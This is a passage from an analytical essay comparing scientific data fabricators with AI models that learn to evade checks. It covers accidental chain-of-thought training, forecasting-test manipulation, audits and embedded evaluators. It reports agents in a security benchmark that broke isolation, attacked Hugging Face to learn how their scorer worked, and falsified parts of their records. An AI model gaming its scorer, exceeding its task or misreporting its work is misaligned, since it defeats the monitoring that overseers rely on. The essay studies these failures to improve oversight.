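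OpenAI has committed to following this advice. Anthropic (2025) said in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. Both companies later found that they had trained on the chain of thought by mistake.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error let the scoring system see the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also disclosed an earlier error that exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

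Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that somebody could have found the larger error by reading exactly what the scoring system received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For the earlier error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, the chance would have been less than 1%.

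It isn't clear how much harm the errors did. An exposed chain of thought affects training only if the score depends on it. A Redwood researcher thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but guesses that these accidents are not the main cause. Anthropic did not rely heavily on reading the reasoning when it assessed Mythos Preview's risks, so the errors mattered less than they would have for a company that did.

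OpenAI automatically searched its past training runs and found that some scoring models had mistakenly been able to read the reasoning of the models they scored. This happened in about 1.5% of the attempts in the affected training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores, and that monitorability had stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of a related model without the error and got the same monitorability.

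Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts most of this analysis and says it removes about 80% of the concern. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in every thousand of the affected attempts, and the scorer had penalized it each time. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall, far too few to show up in an average, but in a very large training run they might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer puts the chance of such an effect at perhaps 3%.

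In other experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. Nearly all of these experiments applied pressure to more attempts than the accident did, and the properties they measured did not change. But they did not measure a model's willingness to mention rare bad intentions, which might change faster. The score that stayed constant had also barely moved when Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three topics, so its stability is weak evidence against a narrow effect of this kind.

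The review also warns against concentrating on these accidents, because training new models on text from older ones, and pressure that spills over from outputs, might affect the reasoning more than a small share of wrongly scored attempts.

### Agents that studied their scorer

In all the training experiments, the model learned about the check only through its reward. An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can also set out to learn about a check. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks in which an agent proves it has broken into a system by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

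METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' motives. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the full chain of thought.

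Within hours of starting to communicate, and days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need the attack to get the answers. But they didn't think the flag would be enough. After reading the published description of ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to go through the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in an unintended way. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended because of unnoticed faults.

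Over the next day or two, most of the activity on the message board was aimed at making an improper success look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about. Expecting one stopped them from simply handing in the flags, but many responded by looking for a better way to cheat. It is unknown whether a real check would have caught them.

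The finding about motive has some weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the communication was missing, and the agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. METR says only that this "seemed" to be the motive.

The investigators could study the agents' motives because the agents wrote about them openly in their reasoning. The agents described the scorer they expected and the disqualification they wanted to avoid, and they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. The messages and commands alone would have shown an attack on a company that might hold the answers, which would have suggested theft. If OpenAI had trained these models with a penalty for reasoning about how to fool a scorer, the same attack could have happened with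 much less evidence of its purpose.

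## How fabricators and trained models compare, and which checks still work once known

How a fabricator or model learns about a check affects whether the check stays useful. Like the psychologists whom Hartgerink and colleagues paid to fake data, the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a check and tried to guess what it would test for, without having seen any results from it. The programming model in Baker and colleagues' experiment instead adapted through a reward after every attempt.

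### Feedback and intent

A researcher who fabricates one paper a year gets about one verdict a year. That verdict is vague, because an editor who rejects the paper may not say whether they doubted the data or found the topic dull. A paper mill gets many more verdicts, and a language model in training can get many thousands.

The number of attempts matters as well as the speed, because selection can only favour something that has happened at least once. In the earlier invented example, hidden cheating began as 1% of attempts. If it had begun as one in a million, it would still have overtaken honest work in the twelfth round of training, provided the model made enough attempts for it to occur. A fabricator who writes 30 papers in a career will almost certainly never hit on such a rare trick by accident, and has to think of it or read about it.

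Fabricators always invent data deliberately, but both they and models in training can get past a particular check without meaning to. This limits how much the threat of a check can deter them. A researcher may stay honest because of a check that nobody has run yet, whereas a penalty in training normally changes a model only through the attempts that are penalized. Agents that reason about how they will be scored, like those in July 2026, are an exception.

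Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, reviewed methods for detecting credit card fraud, money laundering and similar crimes. They point out that new criminals keep entering the field and that many of them don't know which methods caught their predecessors, so investigators should keep using the old tools alongside the new ones. This argument doesn't apply to copies of a trained model, because if training has taught the model to get past a monitor, every copy has the same tendency.

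### What the checker can see and do

An editor usually sees only a finished manuscript, while an AI developer has the training data, the scoring programs, the record of each attempt and saved versions of the model from different stages. The developer can also repeat the training with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a researcher. OpenAI did this after some of its scoring models had accidentally read the reasoning. But a developer with this access may still not look, as Anthropic's accidental training on the chain of thought showed.

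A fabricator can lose their career if a university exposes them, but if an editor only rejects the paper, they can send it to another journal. A model flagged by a monitor loses the reward for that attempt. The developer can set a penalty of any size, but a larger one strengthens the incentive to evade the monitor as well as the incentive to be honest. Which behavior the model learns depends heavily on how much dishonesty the monitor catches, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

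Fabricators can't adapt published data to a check introduced later. When Carlisle tested Fujii's 168 trials in 2012, Fujii could no longer revise the published averages to suit the test. Any new check can therefore be used on existing papers whose fabricators didn't anticipate it, as long as the records survive. Many of Schön's and Stapel's records did not.

Besides rereading old records, developers can put a saved version of a model into the same situation a thousand times, or into one nobody had thought of when they trained it. The saved version doesn't remember earlier runs, whereas a human fabricator would remember the first interview and prepare for the next. The results may not hold for the model's successor, which will have had different training.

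The comparison with fabricators helps predict what happens once passing a check becomes the goal. It is misleading about remedies, because developers can keep a monitor's results out of a model's reward, whereas a journal can't hide its verdict from the author.

### What a strategic forecaster can pass

Economists have studied a mathematical version of the same problem. A forecaster announces the probability of rain each day, and after a fixed number of days, a test compares the forecasts with the weather and passes or fails the forecaster. A fair test should pass somebody who knows the true probabilities, say at least 95% of the time. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that somebody who knows such a test but nothing about the weather can pass it just as reliably, whatever the weather.

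A one-day test shows why this is possible. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% and the forecaster says so. If the test failed that forecast whenever it rained, it would fail a well-informed forecaster half the time, and the same goes for failing it on dry days. The test therefore has to pass a 50% forecast whether or not it rains, so an ignorant forecaster can always pass by saying 50%.

Longer tests are harder to pass. If somebody forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day for 30 days and it rains on 27 of them, the test can safely fail that person, because the chance of 27 or more rainy days would be about four in a million if the forecasts were right. To pass, an ignorant forecaster needs a strategy that uses the weather so far and makes some choices at random.

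Sandroni proved that such a strategy exists with a minimax theorem, a result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Imagine an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. If the opponent first had to reveal the probabilities of every possible sequence of weather, the forecaster could announce the matching forecasts. They would be the truth, so they would pass at least 95% of the time. The theorem says that the forecaster can do equally well without this information, provided both players may choose at random:

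highest pass rate the forecaster can guarantee = lowest pass rate the opponent can force ≥ 95%

One randomised strategy is therefore good enough whatever the weather. Shmaya later extended the result to tests that never end, and to practically any pass/fail rule a tester could write down. One such rule is the calibration test, which checks, for example, that it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

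Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, report that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass, but that these tests require predictions for circumstances that have not arisen. On Monday, for example, the forecaster would have to give the chance of rain on Thursday both if Wednesday is dry and if it is wet.

The theorem applies only loosely to fabricated data. It assumes that the test must pass a truthful forecaster whatever the truth is. Fraud investigators can be stricter because they know something about genuine data, for example that taller people tend to be heavier. Such knowledge can make a big difference even in the mathematical setting. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't beat when the outcomes are known to be exchangeable, meaning that their order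 doesn't affect how probable they are.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows the test in advance, but an investigator can devise a test after the data arrive, as Carlisle did for the trial with only even numerators. The proof shows that a winning strategy exists, but a forecaster still has to work out what it is to use it.

In another respect, fabricators have an easier task than forecasters, because they also make up the results that their claims are checked against. They lose this advantage if somebody repeats the study, because their claims can then be checked against results they don't control.

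### Secret checks

Bolton and Hand make the usual case for keeping detection methods secret. Criminals change their strategies once they know a method is in use, so describing it in detail gives them what they need to evade it. Zimmer and Bousquet reported that publishers withhold details of their screening software for the same reason. But Bolton and Hand also complain that companies don't release their data sets and often censor their results, so outsiders can hardly tell how well the methods work.

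Keeping a check secret has a serious drawback when a false alarm can damage a career. In Bolton and Hand's example, a method classifies 99% of records correctly, but fraud is so rare that only about 9 of every 100 flagged records are fraudulent. A bank can often clear up the other 91 by asking the customer. But an author whose paper fails a secret check may never hear about the flag, and so can't explain, for example, that the patients' ages were rounded or that two columns measure the same thing.

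Openness has also exposed faults in the checks, such as the near-copy cutoff that Pew criticised. A journal could use a secret test with a similar fault for years without anyone noticing.

Secrecy would still help if a journal could limit it to the choice of tests. Suppose the journal publishes ten tests with their measured error rates, but runs only three on each paper, chosen at random. A fabricator who has prepared for seven of the ten has a 71% chance of facing at least one of the other three. An accused author can still see the full analysis and dispute it. Running all ten tests would catch more fakes, but it would take longer and flag more honest papers. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and the tests are independent, ten tests would flag 40% of honest papers, while three would flag 14%. The journal would need stricter thresholds in either case. A fabricator who prepares for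 all ten tests would still pass.

### Random audits

Auditors can also choose the papers at random. This approach doesn't depend on secrecy, and it should deter more people if everyone knows about it. Let a be the share of papers that auditors examine, q the chance that an audit detects a fabricated paper, f the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest author, and L what an accused author loses. An author who fabricates can expect to lose a × q × L, and an honest one a × f × L. If G is what the author gains by inventing a paper instead of doing the research, fabrication doesn't pay on average when

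a × (q − f) × L > G

The false-alarm rate matters because authors gain little from honesty if an audit is likely to accuse them anyway. In the following invented example, audits detect 55% of fabricated papers and wrongly accuse 5% of honest authors. The gain from one fabricated paper is set to 1.

| Loss if accused, compared with the gain from one fabricated paper | Share of papers that auditors must examine |
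|---|---|
| 40 times | 5% |
| 20 times | 10% |
| 5 times | 40% |
| Equal | More than 100%, so audits can't deter |

Even rare audits can deter fabrication if being caught ends a career. But no number of audits will deter it if an author who is caught only has to find another journal, so auditors must be able to report fabrication to an employer or funder.

The risk of being caught also adds up with each fake paper. If a field audits 5% of its papers and audits detect 55% of fakes, someone who fabricates 30 papers has about a 57% chance of being caught at least once. The calculation assumes that people weigh the odds, but the monitored interviewers in Venezuela showed that not everyone does.

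Random audits would also give a better estimate of how common fabrication is. If auditors examined 200 randomly chosen papers and found four fabricated ones, the estimate would be 2%, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5% to 5%. The estimate would still leave out fakes the auditors failed to recognise.

### Records that are costly to fake

The best evidence for an audit is evidence that would take about as much work to invent as to collect, since knowing about the check then doesn't help a fabricator much. Raw records have traditionally been evidence of this kind.

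In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports on 180 manuscripts he handled as editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain* between early 2017 and September 2019. Before sending them to reviewers, he requested the raw data for 41 of them, including complete images of western blots, a laboratory method that shows proteins as dark bands. In 21 cases, the researchers withdrew the manuscript without sending any data. He rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. In seven cases the data didn't match the results in the paper, and in two he found duplicated or improperly cut and pasted images. He sent only one of the 41 papers to reviewers, and the journal accepted it.

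Miyakawa suspects that some of the missing data never existed, but he can't say how much. He had also asked for exact p-values and corrections for multiple tests, which some authors may not have wanted to provide. Others may have found it easier to try a journal that asked for less. Anikin (2025), in *Can I trust this paper?*, treats an unexplained refusal to share data as a warning sign, but mentions honest reasons for withholding data, such as protecting participants or fear that competitors will use it first.

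At the journal *Anaesthesia*, by contrast, most authors sent their patient records. That journal asked everyone, while Miyakawa asked only when results looked "too beautiful to be true", with very little variation or huge effects. His figures therefore describe suspicious manuscripts, and we can infer little from them about ordinary ones. They also leave out careful fabricators because, as he acknowledges, he would not have sent a request to somebody who invented modest effects with realistic variation. Asking a random sample of authors would have closed this gap.

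Other journals later published 14 of the 40 manuscripts that Miyakawa had rejected or authors had withdrawn. Twelve of the 14 appeared in journals whose policies required or encouraged authors to share data with readers. Miyakawa's team asked all 12 groups for their data. Ten didn't reply, one refused, and one sent data for one sample per condition instead of six. The policies evidently did little to make authors share data after publication. In March 2020, *Molecular Brain* began requiring authors to deposit their data as a condition of publication, with exceptions for reasons such as patient confidentiality.

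Raw records are becoming easier to fake, however, as Taloni and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o showed. Images are too. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* reports on a study in which 17 radiologists examined 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. When they didn't know the study's purpose, only 41% spontaneously noticed AI-generated images in the set that included ChatGPT's. Once warned, they classified an average of 75% of the images in that set correctly, and more experienced radiologists did no better.

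The researchers recommend that the machine attach a cryptographic signature when it takes the image. The signature is a code that the machine calculates from the file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check which machine recorded the file and whether even a single pixel has changed since. The method can be public because only the secret key has to stay hidden. The signature doesn't show that the X-ray belongs to the patient named in the trial, so an auditor would still have to compare it with appointment records or contact the patient.

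### Visits and replications

A site visit tests whether the people and equipment in a study exist. Visitors can ask to see a patient's blood sample, a laboratory's purchase records or the place where an experiment happened. Stapel could not have shown them such a place. Visits cost far more than statistical tests, so it makes sense to visit a random sample of sites, plus those where the data look unusual. Visits will miss fraud by somebody who does real work at the site and then changes the results.

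Independent replication is the most expensive check, and a fabricator can do little to influence its outcome. But honest studies often fail to replicate too. Miyakawa cites projects that reproduced about 36% of results in psychology and 11% to 25% in cancer research. Suppose 2% of studies are fabricated, none of those replicate, and 36% of the honest ones do. A failed replication would raise the probability of fabrication only from 2% to about 3%.

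Replication is a good way to find out whether a claim is right, but a poor way to identify fraud. A fabricator may guess a true effect, so a successful replication doesn't prove that the original study was honest. A failed attempt can still start an investigation, as it did in LaCour's case.

### Held-out checks and outside evaluators for AI

For a trained model, the simplest way to keep a known monitor useful is to leave it out of the reward and use a separate check, such as Baker and colleagues' restored tests, to find what the monitor misses. Somebody has to keep the results separate from training, which is difficult when the same company trains the model, checks it and wants to release it.

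Outside evaluators can take over part of this work. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

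In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. This is a compromise between secrecy and publication, since outsiders see confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, but that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

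Readers may still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, but outsiders can't check the reasoning that connects the two, just as they can't check a publisher's secret screening software.

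OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a programme with four organisations. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will examine OpenAI's largest reward-based training run so far and look for misconduct that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. This comes close to a held-out check on the monitors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI. Their questions include whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

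Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits of another of these projects. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and reward hacking. It may read raw chains of thought and run some of its own evaluations, which OpenAI's models presumably haven't trained on. OpenAI can refuse requests for further access, but Transluce can report which ones it refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the programme but objects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access.

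Even an independent evaluation can stop being held-out. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse what happens inside the models, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to make safety improvements. That is a good reason to commission the work, but if they change a model until Goodfire's methods no longer find a problem, someone will need a different method to check whether the problem is gone.
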